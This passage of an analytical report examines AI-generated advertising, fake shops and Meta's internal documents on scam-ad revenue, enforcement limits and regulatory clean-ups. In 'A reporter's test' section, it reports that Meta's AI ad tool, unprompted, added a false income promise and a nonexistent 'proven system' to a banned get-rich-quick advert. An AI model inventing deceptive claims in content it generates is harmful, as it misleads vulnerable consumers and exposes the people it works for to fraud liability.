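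However, a new fake shop is also a small, inexperienced advertiser, and it saves the same $99.96. The study can't distinguish fake shops from honest small advertisers, so its finding supports cheap image tools only if most small advertisers are honest or the platform checks them well.

One group, arbitrage advertisers, got significantly fewer clicks from AI-generated images than from human-made ones in 2023. These advertisers pay for clicks that lead to pages full of more profitable adverts. Exner and colleagues suggest that they had already perfected their existing methods.

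That finding may be out of date. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks of "made for advertising" sites that attract visitors with generated adverts for virtual girlfriends. The networks drew more than two million visits a month in early 2026, according to the measurement firm DoubleVerify. Visitors found low-quality AI-generated pages carrying adverts from real brands.

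### Sales and returns

A click matters to an honest seller mainly if it leads to a sale. In campaigns aimed at purchases, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human-made images in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. The estimate slightly favoured AI but was imprecise. It provides no evidence that AI images attracted clicks from people with little interest in buying.

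Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, measured sales directly. They report seven randomised experiments at a large cross-border online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. The retailer employed one of the authors, and two others worked for it as consultants. The experiments tested text and customer service rather than pictures:

| Use of AI | Compared with | Result |
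|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering questions before a purchase | An automatic message that no service was available | 16.3% more sales |
| Translating and refining searches | Basic translation | 2.9% more sales |
| Product descriptions added to the page | Existing descriptions, if any | 2.1% more sales |
| Marketing messages sent to phones | Standard messages written by staff | No significant change in sales, but 3.0% more buyers |
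| Titles of adverts on Google | Sellers' own titles | No significant change in sales |

The chatbot's gain is large mostly because of the baseline it was compared with. In a further comparison with human agents, its service was about as good as theirs. Of the content tested, the product descriptions are the most similar to a shop page. Nearly half of the retailer's own products previously had little or no text, so some of the extra sales probably came from telling buyers things they needed to know.

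Across 1.2 million products, AI-generated advert titles received fewer views and clicks than the sellers' titles. Fang and colleagues think this was because the model, which had not been trained for retail advertising, left out keywords that shoppers search for.

The researchers also tracked returns for a year. Buyers who saw the AI descriptions returned 3.9% fewer orders, and those sent AI-written marketing messages returned 11.4% fewer. Customer ratings did not fall significantly in any experiment that had ratings data. This is the best evidence that generated retail content can increase sales without disappointing buyers, but it comes from an established retailer with real goods and a returns system, so it can't be applied to a shop that resists refunds or disappears.

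Another of the seven experiments tested an AI agent that helped sellers contest chargebacks. It increased their success rate by 15%, according to the retailer's own analysis. The experiment did not measure whether the sellers deserved to win. Some of the buyers may have been wrong to ask for their money back, but a fake boutique could use the same kind of tool against buyers who were right.

### What clicks leave out

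Two adverts with the same click-through rate and sales can lead to very different numbers of refunds. Ju and Aral went further than most by measuring how long people read the think tank's report after clicking, but the report was delivered instantly, so the experiment couldn't test for problems with physical goods, such as clothes arriving in the wrong fabric.

Measuring returns would help, but a low return rate could mean that customers are happy or that the seller, like some of the false boutiques, has made returns too expensive to be worthwhile. To tell which, researchers would need to ask buyers whether the product matched its picture, or order a random sample of the advertised products.

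Trust is even harder to measure by comparing adverts. Suppose years of misleading pictures make people 20% less likely to click on any advert. The click-through rate would fall from 0.76% to 0.61% for the generated advert and from 0.65% to 0.52% for the other. An experiment comparing the two would still find the generated advert 17% ahead, although both sellers and the platform had lost a fifth of their clicks. A platform could look for this loss by removing generated adverts from some users' feeds for a year, then comparing how often those users and everyone else click on adverts that aren't generated.

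## Surveys and complaint figures on acceptance and losses

In experiments, AI-generated adverts do about as well as human-made ones, or better, as long as they look real and aren't labelled as AI-generated. In polls, however, more Americans dislike AI-made adverts than like them, and many say such adverts have misled them.

### What people say they accept

In August 2026, Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* reported the results of a US poll run with Bentley University. The question was "How do you feel about businesses using artificial intelligence to create ads?", and Bentley University lists five possible answers, from very positive to very negative. Of those polled, 49% answered negatively, 19% positively and 32% neither. Adults under 30 were the most negative, at 66%.

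People were more tolerant when Gallup asked about particular uses. Three-quarters accepted AI for brainstorming and early drafts if the business disclosed it, and 53% accepted it for the final text, images or video, so at least a third of adults accept AI-made adverts without feeling positive about them. But 62% objected to AI-made people or voices, even with disclosure. Most Americans would therefore probably accept an advert that shows a real coat against an AI-generated street, but not one that shows an AI-generated person wearing the coat.

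In a poll of 900 Korean users of YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, published by the research firm Opensurvey in September 2026, 85.6% wanted platforms to disclose AI content, and 54.1% called this absolutely necessary (Lee, 2026, *8 in 10 Korean social media users want AI content labels*). The 54.1% may be the better guide to how much people care, because it is easy to agree with a proposal that seems to have no downside. About 38% wanted the notice to specify which parts of a post used AI, which would distinguish a generated background from a generated product.

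Some polls come from organisations that advise or represent advertisers. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, surveyed 1,539 US consumers in October 2025. Half said they would prefer to buy from brands that don't use generative AI in adverts and other messages to customers. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for online advertising, got a more favourable result. Tubefilter's *An AI “perception gap” is separating consumers from brands* (2026) reports the IAB's finding that 45% of Gen Z and millennial consumers, roughly those under 45, feel positive about AI-generated adverts.

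Age can't explain why this is so much higher than Gallup's 19%, because Gallup's youngest respondents were the most negative. Gallup's neutral option may explain part of the gap. But if the neutral respondents had been forced to choose and had split evenly, only 35% would have been positive.

### What people say they have lost

The AFP report on heated robes that Tuoi Tre News published also says that AI-generated adverts have duped 43% of Americans, citing an unnamed October 2026 shopping survey. This is almost certainly a survey by Auros, which calls itself "the human network behind AI". Sostav's *43% американцев столкнулись с вводящей в заблуждение рекламой с ИИ* (2026), an article in a Russian trade publication, describes the 43% as Americans who think that adverts using AI have misled them, and links to the results on the website of the polling firm Talker Research. The 43% could include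 people who lost no money, such as someone who admired a lamp, realised that it was fake and closed the page.

Auros's Australian results suggest that far more people have felt duped by AI advertising than have received goods that didn't match the advert. Dynamic Business' *Why that 'perfect' product photo might be costing shoppers trust* reports that 42% of 1,000 Australians had felt duped by such advertising. Of those surveyed, 59% had bought a product advertised using AI, and 13% of these buyers, or about 8% of everyone surveyed, said that what arrived did not match the advert. The 8% is a rough figure, because another 25% of the buyers said the product was accurate and the article doesn't account for the rest.

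Only 36% of the Australians who had bought a falsely advertised product asked for a refund. Others gave the item away (27%) or threw it away (19%). If 36% of its customers asked for refunds, the false boutique in the earlier example could afford to return half the purchase price, but not all of it.

The security firm Malwarebytes asked about scams rather than misleading adverts. It surveyed 1,500 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland in March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fake stores can look ready for your holiday order* (2026). CyberSec24's *AI-Generated Fake Stores Target Holiday Shoppers* (2026) reports that 28% of respondents had experienced an AI-related shopping scam in the previous year. The share was 42% among Gen Z and 9% among baby boomers and older people. Younger people may meet more of these scams, or they may be quicker to suspect AI when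 a purchase goes wrong.

In April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked US adults a narrower question and got a much lower figure. Thirty-six percent said they had at some time bought something online that never arrived or was counterfeit, and got no refund, and 12% said this had happened in the past year.

Pew's yearly figure is less than half of Malwarebytes' 28%, even though Pew's question covered purchases with or without AI. Pew left out buyers who got their money back, while Malwarebytes counted people whose goods merely looked very different from the pictures. Malwarebytes also asked almost a year later and mostly in other countries, so some of the difference could be real.

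### What people report to the authorities

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 56,478 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center about non-payment or non-delivery in 2025, with losses of $503 million. This category is the closest to fake shops, but it also includes complaints from sellers who shipped goods and never got paid.

The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of non-profit organisations in the United States and Canada, collects scam reports through its Scam Tracker website. It published more than 146,000 reports in 2025, according to the BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026). About 28% concerned online purchases, and people mentioned clothing more than any other product. Nearly nine in ten of the online purchase reports included a loss, and the median loss was $68.

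The FBI's figures average about $8,900 per complaint, roughly 130 times the BBB's median. One reason is that a few large losses can raise an average without changing the median. If nine people lose $68 each and a tenth loses $88,500, the average is about $8,900 and the median is still $68. People may also be more willing to contact the FBI about an expensive purchase than a cheap one.

Very few victims contact either organisation. Pew's 12% is about 32 million American adults, or more than 500 for every non-payment or non-delivery complaint to the FBI. If each lost only $68, the total would be about $2.2 billion, more than four times the FBI's figure. In a BBB survey of 2,820 people who had reported a scam, respondents were less sure how to report a fake advert on social media than a phishing email or a phone scam. Platforms may therefore hear from only a small share of the people their adverts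 mislead.

The same survey bears on whether fraud drives users away, an important question in the economic models. Of the respondents, 14.7% had lost money to scams at least three times. They most often reported dealing with scammers on Facebook (56.1%), followed by Instagram (17.5%) and TikTok (11.3%). These answers cover all kinds of scam, not just shopping, and people who report scams may not be typical. But they show that some victims stay exposed to fraud long enough to lose money again.

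### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 report, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of this came from investment scams, which leaves $261 million for everything else, including shopping. The FBI adds the tag "AI related" to complaints that already have a crime type, so some of these losses may also be counted in the $503 million.

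Faisal (2026), in *AI Ads Are Flooding Black Friday With Fake Gifts*, reports that the BBB counted 1,855 scam reports mentioning AI last year and 4,312 so far in 2026, a rise of 132%. The BBB Institute says its staff search the written reports for AI-related words. This search can wrongly include complaints about robocalls and ordinary chatbots, and it misses scams in which the victim didn't notice or mention AI.

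A count like this depends on four things:

complaints mentioning AI = victims × share whose scam used AI × share of those who recognise it × share of those who report it

Suppose fake shops cheat 100,000 people a year, and half of these victims buy from shops that use AI. If 10% of those 50,000 people recognise the AI and 2% of those who recognise it report it, there are 100 complaints. If recognition rises to 20% and reporting to 3%, there are 300 complaints, although the amount of fraud hasn't changed.

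Greenwich Free Press' *BBB Report Highlights Riskiest Scams and Growing Fraud Trends* says that all reports to Scam Tracker rose from 81,000 in 2024 to 146,000 in 2025. WisBusiness' *AI-powered scams on the rise in Wisconsin, driving higher consumer financial losses* (2026) says that in the first seven months of 2026, all scam reports in Wisconsin rose 132% compared with 2025, and those mentioning AI rose 238%. The share mentioning AI therefore grew by about 46%. Across the BBB's whole area, reports mentioning AI rose 132%. If all reports there also rose 132%, the share mentioning AI did not change.

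The Wisconsin counts are also probably very small. The published percentages are consistent with reports mentioning AI rising from 13 to 44, with 24 of the 44 involving a loss. The average loss rose from $778 to $5,587, but in a group of that size one large investment loss could account for most of the increase.

According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, a Microsoft team analysed 531,000 fraud reports made to AARP and the Better Business Bureau. Scams that victims identified as AI-enabled increased 20-fold between 2023 and 2025. Greater awareness alone probably doesn't explain so large a rise, but the analysis depends on what victims noticed.

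Commercial interests can also affect which numbers reach the public. Bot Mutiny points out that Malwarebytes sells security products and promotes its own checking tools alongside its findings. An Auros manager used the Australian results to recommend that businesses test AI with real consumers, which sounds close to what a "human network" would sell. A broad question such as "have you felt duped?" is enough to produce a large percentage, so neither company needs to have falsified anything.

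### Why people click on adverts they say they dislike

In the largest click study, the difference in clicks between AI-made and human-made adverts was too small to distinguish from zero. One might expect AI-made adverts to get far fewer clicks if half of Americans dislike them.

One explanation is that people don't recognise the adverts. Gallup found that 79% of Americans had seen adverts in the past 30 days that looked AI-made, but people can't report AI-made adverts that they took for real. FF News' *Spot the Fake* describes a test by the bank Santander in which only one in four Britons identified an AI-generated Christmas advert. When Auros showed people six product images, Americans correctly identified fully generated products 42% of the time.

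When Auros's respondents saw a real product that AI had visually enhanced, 60% said it was fully generated. They were more likely to call a product fake when it was real and enhanced than when it was fake. This could be due to the products Auros chose, since it used only six images. In Australia, for example, 74% of respondents thought a real 3D waterfall rug was fully generated. Still, an honest shop that enhances its photographs with AI may lose customers who suspect its products are fake.

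*AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones* (Peruta, 2026) reports on a study of 3,000 US consumers in which AI adverts did worse even when people couldn't tell which ones were AI-generated.

Another possibility is that people dislike AI adverts in general but care more about other things when they see a particular one. The Korean poll supports this. Among respondents who recalled a negative reaction to an advert, 13.2% said it stood out because it looked AI-made, fewer than said it was exaggerated (20.7%) or that they saw it repeatedly (18.7%). A low price may also outweigh the general dislike. In a McAfee survey covered by KnowBe4's *Online Shoppers Increasingly Ignore Scam Warning Signs* (2026), 40% of consumers said they would trust a lower-priced deal without verifying it first.

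A survey by the marketing firm Tinuiti is weak evidence of the same conflict. eMarketer's *Consumers wary of AI-generated marketing content, AI-driven ad targeting* reports that almost half of US consumers think brands using AI content in adverts come across as fraudulent, and that 61% would still buy from one. The two groups could be mostly different people. If "almost half" means 45%, as few as 6% of consumers might hold both views.

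Clicks are a poor measure of approval. People click out of curiosity, by accident or to check a price, and even a successful advert gets fewer than one click per hundred showings. If half of the audience never clicked on generated adverts and the other half clicked 1.52% of the time, the overall click-through rate would be 0.76%, the same as for Shop A's generated picture.

But this can't be the whole explanation. If half the audience refused to click on generated adverts, the other half would have to click on them twice as often as on human-made ones to keep the totals equal. That seems unlikely when only 19% of Americans feel positive about such adverts, so many people who dislike them must be clicking anyway.

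The Google label test suggests that the first two explanations both matter. Labelled adverts got about 42% fewer clicks than unlabelled, fully generated ones, so many people had probably not realised that AI made the unlabelled adverts, or had not thought about it. But the labelled adverts still got more than half as many clicks, so plenty of people will click on an advert even when it is labelled as AI-made.

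An advertising system that learns from clicks cannot distinguish a viewer who likes generated adverts from one who hasn't noticed them. This may be one reason advertising executives misjudge their audience. In the IAB study, 82% of executives believed young consumers felt positive about AI-generated adverts, while 45% of young consumers did. The gap had widened by five percentage points in two years.

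## Internal Meta documents on revenue from scam ads

In November and December 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters used internal Meta documents to report what the company knew about fraud on its platforms and how much money it was prepared to lose by removing it. Surveys and complaint figures can't show either, because they come from the people who saw the adverts or bought the goods. The documents come from several Meta divisions and date from 2021 to 2025, according to *Meta’s Expanding Exposure to Scam Ads* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). Horwitz and Tham later won a Pulitzer Prize, and the full reports are on the Pulitzer website.

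Reuters chose which documents to quote, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". A memo records what one team thought at one time, and a team that wants more staff has a reason to make its problem look large. The documents cover scams of every kind, including investment frauds, and don't separate out the adverts made with AI. They are better evidence of how managers weighed fraud against revenue than of how many fake shops advertise on Facebook.

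### Estimates of the revenue

In late 2024, Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its revenue that year, or about $16 billion. This total includes adverts for illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products, so not all of it comes from fraud. Meta estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from the narrower category of "higher risk" scam adverts, which show clear signs of fraud, and that it showed them 15 billion times a day.

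Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". Stone said Meta later found that the true share was lower because the estimate included many legitimate adverts, but would not give a new figure. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports Meta's statement that fraud accounts for less than 10% of revenue, so the true share could still be close to the original estimate. Even if half of the $16 billion came from legitimate adverts, the rest would be $8 billion.

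The 15 billion figure counts showings, not separate adverts. Meta had 3.56 billion daily users in early 2026, according to the County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), so the average user would see about four of these adverts a day. Some see many more, because people who click on scam ads tend to see others. Dividing the $7 billion by a year's showings gives a price of about $1.28 per thousand. This price is rough because the two estimates come from different documents, but it suggests that a fraudster could reach one person for about an eighth of a cent.

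Meta's main evidence of progress is that users report fewer scam ads. Stone told Reuters that reports had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) gives a fall of more than 50% in 15 months. People may have seen fewer scam ads, recognised fewer of them, or stopped bothering to report them. For example, if people saw 30% fewer scam ads and were 40% less likely to report each one, reports would fall by 58%.

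Users had some reason to stop reporting scams. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that people filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Its goal was to reduce this to 75%. The reports concerned messages rather than adverts, but someone who gets no answer after reporting a message may not report a scam advert.

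### When Meta bans an advertiser

Meta bans an advertiser only if its software puts the chance of fraud at 95% or more. In the economic models, a threshold that high can mean that fraud does the platform little harm or that honest customers are very valuable to it. Small accounts help distinguish between these explanations. Meta was stricter with them, but still blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, according to a 2024 document. Some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open.

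In a 2022 analysis, 70% of new advertisers on Meta's platforms were promoting scams, illegal goods or products that Meta classed as "low quality". According to Stone, Meta regularly shuts down such accounts, some on the day they open.

Meta's rules were part of the problem, as well as its threshold. In autumn 2024, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. The rest included offers of 80% off a designer fashion brand. A presentation described them as violating "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Software that enforced rules like these perfectly would still allow many fake shops.

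Meta did not always ban advertisers even after its employees had singled them out. In 2025, a Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one report and found two still running more than six months later. Meta removed both after Reuters asked about them.

### Penalty bids

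In 2024, Meta began to charge suspected fraudsters more for ads if they fell below the threshold for a ban, a practice called a penalty bid. A simple version divides the suspect's score in the ad auction by a fixed number, the handicap. If the suspect still wins, it pays the runner-up's score multiplied by the handicap.

In an invented example, a fake shop's advert scores $19.50 per thousand showings and an honest rival's scores $13.00. Meta's formula may be more complicated.

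| Handicap | Fake shop's reduced score | Honest shop's score | Winner | Platform earns per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $19.50 | $13.00 | Fake shop | $13.00 |
| 1.4 | $13.93 | $13.00 | Fake shop | $18.20 |
| 2 | $9.75 | $13.00 | Honest shop | $9.75 |

With a handicap of 1.4, shoppers see the fake shop's advert as often as before, and the platform earns 40% more from it. With a handicap of 2, the honest shop wins the slot but has to beat only the fake shop's reduced score, so the platform's revenue falls to $9.75. If another honest shop scored $12.00, revenue would fall only to that amount.

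The suspect starts losing the auction at a handicap of 1.5. Just below that, the platform collects almost $19.50, the most it can get from this auction. A platform trying to earn as much as possible from suspects would therefore set the handicap slightly below the point at which they lose, while one trying to protect users would set it well above that point.

Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. The documents Reuters saw similarly describe higher prices as partly offsetting the revenue lost from scam ads that no longer ran.

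Revenue fell, whereas it would have risen if suspected advertisers had simply paid the penalty and kept their showings. In the example, the platform gains $5.20 for every thousand showings a fake shop keeps and loses $3.25 for every thousand the shop loses. Total revenue therefore falls only if fake shops lose more than 62% of the showings they would have won, or more than 84% if the second honest shop is also bidding, which limits the platform's loss. Real auctions vary far more than this, and the penalty may also have driven away honest advertisers that the software wrongly suspected. Still, Meta's account is more consistent with a penalty that often made suspects lose auctions than with one that they mostly just paid.

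The penalty did not remove all scam adverts. In December 2024, Meta estimated that they were shown 15 billion times a day, though the estimate may rely on data from before the penalty took full effect. Beijing Tengze Technology was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide when Meta found that more than half of the company's adverts broke the rules against deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more instead of banning it. Meta says it later cut ties with the company, whose listed headquarters turned out not to exist.

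Santa Clara County, which is suing Meta in California, alleges that the policy also hurts honest advertisers, because scam ads displace legitimate ads and raise their price. Its complaint relies on public reports rather than new documents. Both effects can occur in the example. When the handicap is 1.4, the honest shop loses the slot. When the handicap is 2 and the next honest shop scores $9.00, the honest shop wins but pays $9.75, because the fake shop is still bidding. A ban on the fake shop would lower that price to $9.00.

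### Limits on lost revenue

According to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion, and it included revenue lost from honest adverts blocked by mistake as well as from scams. The manager in charge had written to staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails," but Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

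How strict the $135 million limit was depends on whether Meta counted the revenue from replacement ads, which Reuters does not report. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the most legal risk. If every removal lost Meta the full price of the ad, the team could have removed less than 4% of them. But other advertisers usually fill an empty slot. If they replaced 90% of the lost revenue, the team could have removed almost 40% of these ads within the same limit.

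Meta has told investors publicly that its work against illicit advertising reduces its revenue and that the effect may become "material". This is stronger evidence of a conflict between revenue and enforcement than a leaked memo, because a company can be sued for misleading its investors.

### Fines and targets

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads. In a November 2024 document, the company compared these fines with the $3.5 billion it earned every six months from scam ads, such as those that falsely claimed to represent a brand or public figure. It concluded that this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement". According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more thoroughly. Stone denied that this was company policy.

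The disputed estimates don't affect the comparison much, because the $3.5 billion figure would exceed the expected fines unless it were several times too high. But a profit-seeking company cares less about the total fine than about how much the fine would fall if it removed more scams. If Meta expected to pay $1 billion however many scams it removed, the fine would give it no financial reason to ban another fake shop.

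Having to compensate victims could change Meta's incentives more than fines would. Another internal analysis estimated that rules making Meta liable for its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is more than its estimated annual worldwide revenue from higher-risk scam ads, and the liability would probably grow with the number of people cheated. In Hua and Spier's model, a platform in this situation starts checking its advertisers.

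Meta responded to the risk of regulation. In October 2024, executives presented chief executive Mark Zuckerberg with a "moderate" plan that concentrated on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. This supports the prediction that platforms enforce more strictly where fines are higher, although it doesn't show whether Meta changed the 95% threshold.

After the meeting, executives set targets to cut the share of revenue from adverts for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Revenue from these adverts would fall more slowly than their share, because Meta is growing. Its total revenue was $164.5 billion in 2024 and about $201 billion in 2025, so cutting the share by 28%, from 10.1% to 7.3%, would cut revenue from these adverts by 12%, from $16.6 billion to $14.7 billion.

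That growth is also evidence about whether a loss of trust is enough to make a platform reduce fraud. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in a year when, by its own estimates, fraud was widespread. In April 2026, it reported that it was showing 19% more adverts than a year earlier. Meta might have grown faster with less fraud, but too few users and advertisers left to stop its growth.

In 2022, Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams could upset advertisers and public figures and reduce revenue. A fake boutique with invented owners does not impersonate a celebrity or major brand, so it would have been a low priority. Stone said Meta has since greatly increased the number of staff working on scam ads.

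### The crackdown on advertisers in China

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned more than $18 billion from these advertisers in 2024, about 11% of its revenue. It calculated that 19% of this money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. The fraud usually came from small and medium-sized businesses that advertised through agencies. The two biggest Chinese advertisers, the retailers Shein and Temu, were not the source, according to the documents.

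Meta set up a special team, and in the second half of 2024 the share of revenue from banned adverts fell from 19% to 9%. According to a late 2024 document, Meta then asked the team to pause its work after a change in strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, ended a freeze on new Chinese agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By the middle of 2025, the share had risen to about 16%.

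Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure. According to Stone, Zuckerberg told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone also said the teams doubled their goal for reducing fraud (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). Meta says it blocked or removed 46 million adverts from its Chinese partners in 18 months.

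According to a February 2025 document, Meta would no longer try to bring Chinese adverts up to the standard of those from elsewhere, but would "maintain the % of global harm" they caused. This is hard to reconcile with redoubled efforts in China. Stone said Meta made the decision to focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

Several things changed at once, so the rise to 16% can't be blamed on the loss of the team alone. Fraudsters may also have adapted. The earlier fall is easier to interpret, because it shows that Meta could halve the share of banned adverts in about six months. This is the best evidence in the documents that some fraud remained because of business decisions, not only because it was hard to detect. Liu and colleagues had suggested on theoretical grounds that the same was true of weak moderation software.

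The crackdown was also expensive. Ten percent of Meta's Chinese revenue is about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of its worldwide revenue in 2024. Other advertisers would have had to replace about 87% of that money for an equally large crackdown to stay within the later 0.15% limit.

In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had bought $28 million of rule-breaking adverts in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came through accounts with special protection from enforcement. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies that controlled these protected accounts, a colleague replied that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million, a tenth of the total, and first checked that colleagues in charge of growth had no objection. Stone said that these numbers weren't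 final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity operations, told Lazarus that the company could measure how often each agency's adverts broke the rules and drop the worst agencies. In early 2025, Meta began paying agencies less if they brought in too many scams. Like a penalty bid, this lower pay makes fraud less profitable but doesn't necessarily end it.

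### Searches of the ad library

In 2024, Japanese officials were searching Meta's ad library to see how well the company dealt with scams, and Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser. Its staff found the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to look for scam ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

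These deletions protected some people because they removed the adverts from Facebook and Instagram as well as the library. But staff also described the aim as making bad adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, staff had gone four days without finding any bad adverts. A Japanese legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent adverts were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the requirement.

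Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country, and officials' usual searches would find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the number of scam ads falls by only 5%, but the officials' searches find none. The searches then show only that Meta has checked the same keywords, and no longer give a rough idea of how common scam ads are.

Stone said there is nothing misleading about removing scam ads from the library, and that fewer scams there mean fewer on the platform. The second claim is true of the ads Meta deletes, but it would be true of scam ads in general only if Meta searched just as hard for those that officials were unlikely to find.

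Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators elsewhere, including the United States, Europe, India, Australia and Brazil. Staff compiled keyword lists for each country to "mimic what regulators may search for". They also considered ending keyword searches, but decided not to because regulators might object. The Consumer Federation of America has since included the clean-up in a lawsuit against Meta, according to the Tech Justice Law Project.

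Rhode Island claims that scam ads are still easy to find in the library despite the clean-up, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. One of the state's examples is an advert for a supposed 45-day treatment that reverses Alzheimer's disease. The library held over 2,000 versions of it.

### A reporter's test

Most of the documents concern fraud in general, but Horwitz also tested what Meta's own AI tools would do with a dishonest advert. In November 2025, Horwitz created one that asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week on their money, which compounds to a return of more than 14,000% over a year. Meta's rules ban get-rich-quick schemes. Horwitz told advertising agencies that the adverts broke these rules, then placed them through the agencies. Lawyers had checked the wording, and Horwitz did not intend to take anyone's money.

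Before the adverts ran, Meta's Advantage+ system offered ten variants, some with AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One text began, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". The original advert had only a question, so the tool had added the promise and a system that didn't exist. It suggested that Horwitz approve all ten so it could test them and spend more on the best performers. Horwitz declined, partly because some of the claims would have broken Reuters' rule against false statements.

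The original adverts began running within 20 minutes. More than 20,000 people saw them, and over three dozen got in touch, including a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told them all that the advert was a test.

This is one advert from one reporter, so it can't show how often Meta's tools make scams more persuasive. But it shows that the tool could produce a false claim without being asked for one, and that Meta's checks did not stop it from doing so for a banned type of advert. An honest seller could have the same problem if the tool described a polyester coat as wool. Who wrote the words may also matter legally. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes a case in which a court refused Meta immunity because its AI had allegedly contributed to a scam ad's text, before dismissing the case on other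 grounds.

### Google and TikTok

The documents include some comparisons with competitors, though these come from Meta's staff and consultants rather than the competitors' records. In April 2025, Meta's staff reviewed online forums where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded, "It is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google." Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, reported that TikTok was "stricter" and that Google required thorough identity checks. Fraudsters' opinions are some evidence, because they have a practical interest in knowing which platform is easiest to use, but neither study measured how many scam ads each platform showed.

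Figures from outside Meta also link its platforms to a large share of scams. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than double the share of all other social platforms combined. Police in Singapore reported in February 2024 that over 90% of social media fraud cases involved Facebook or Instagram. But Meta's platforms are so large that they would account for many cases even if they were no riskier than others. The figures also include scams that began with a message or a free listing rather than an ad.

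Platformer compares the 415 million scam ads that Google removed in 2024 with the 134 million that Meta had removed by late 2025, and takes this as a sign that Meta is doing worse. This is weak evidence, because a platform can remove more ads either by searching harder or by attracting more fraud, and the two companies may count differently. Platformer also notes that no platform publishes the share of its ads that are scams, which would settle the question.

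The problem extends beyond Meta. *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions that consumer groups filed complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google in May 2026. *Attorney General Neronha, coalition sue Amazon over deceptive advertising scheme* (Rhode Island Attorney General, 2026) alleges that Amazon used artificial bids to raise advertisers' costs, not that it tolerated scams.

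### Meta's figures for 2026

Meta has begun to publish data on scams but has not released a new estimate of what it earns from them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and will publish fuller data later. The 92% applies only to ads that Meta found. If it missed as many as it removed, it would have caught 46% of all scam ads before anyone reported them. The figure also doesn't measure how many people saw an ad before Meta removed it.

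The total is higher than the 134 million that Meta reported in December 2025, as PPC Land (2026) points out. Stone had already given the 134 million figure in early November, so Meta removed the other 25 million over about two months, roughly the same monthly rate as before.

In March 2026, Meta set a goal of getting 90% of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year, up from 70%, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. Even if it succeeds, unverified advertisers would still supply about $20 billion a year at 2025 levels, which could easily include spending by small fake shops.

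The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), issued on 3 December, gives the documents some independent support. Its investigators found millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, shown billions of times in the European Union. Some used AI to impersonate public figures. The Commission also found that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than half in user reports.

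The findings are preliminary, and Meta can still contest them. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected them and said it had removed 159 million scam ads "in the last year alone". Meta had already given that number for 2025, so it probably doesn't cover removals in 2026.

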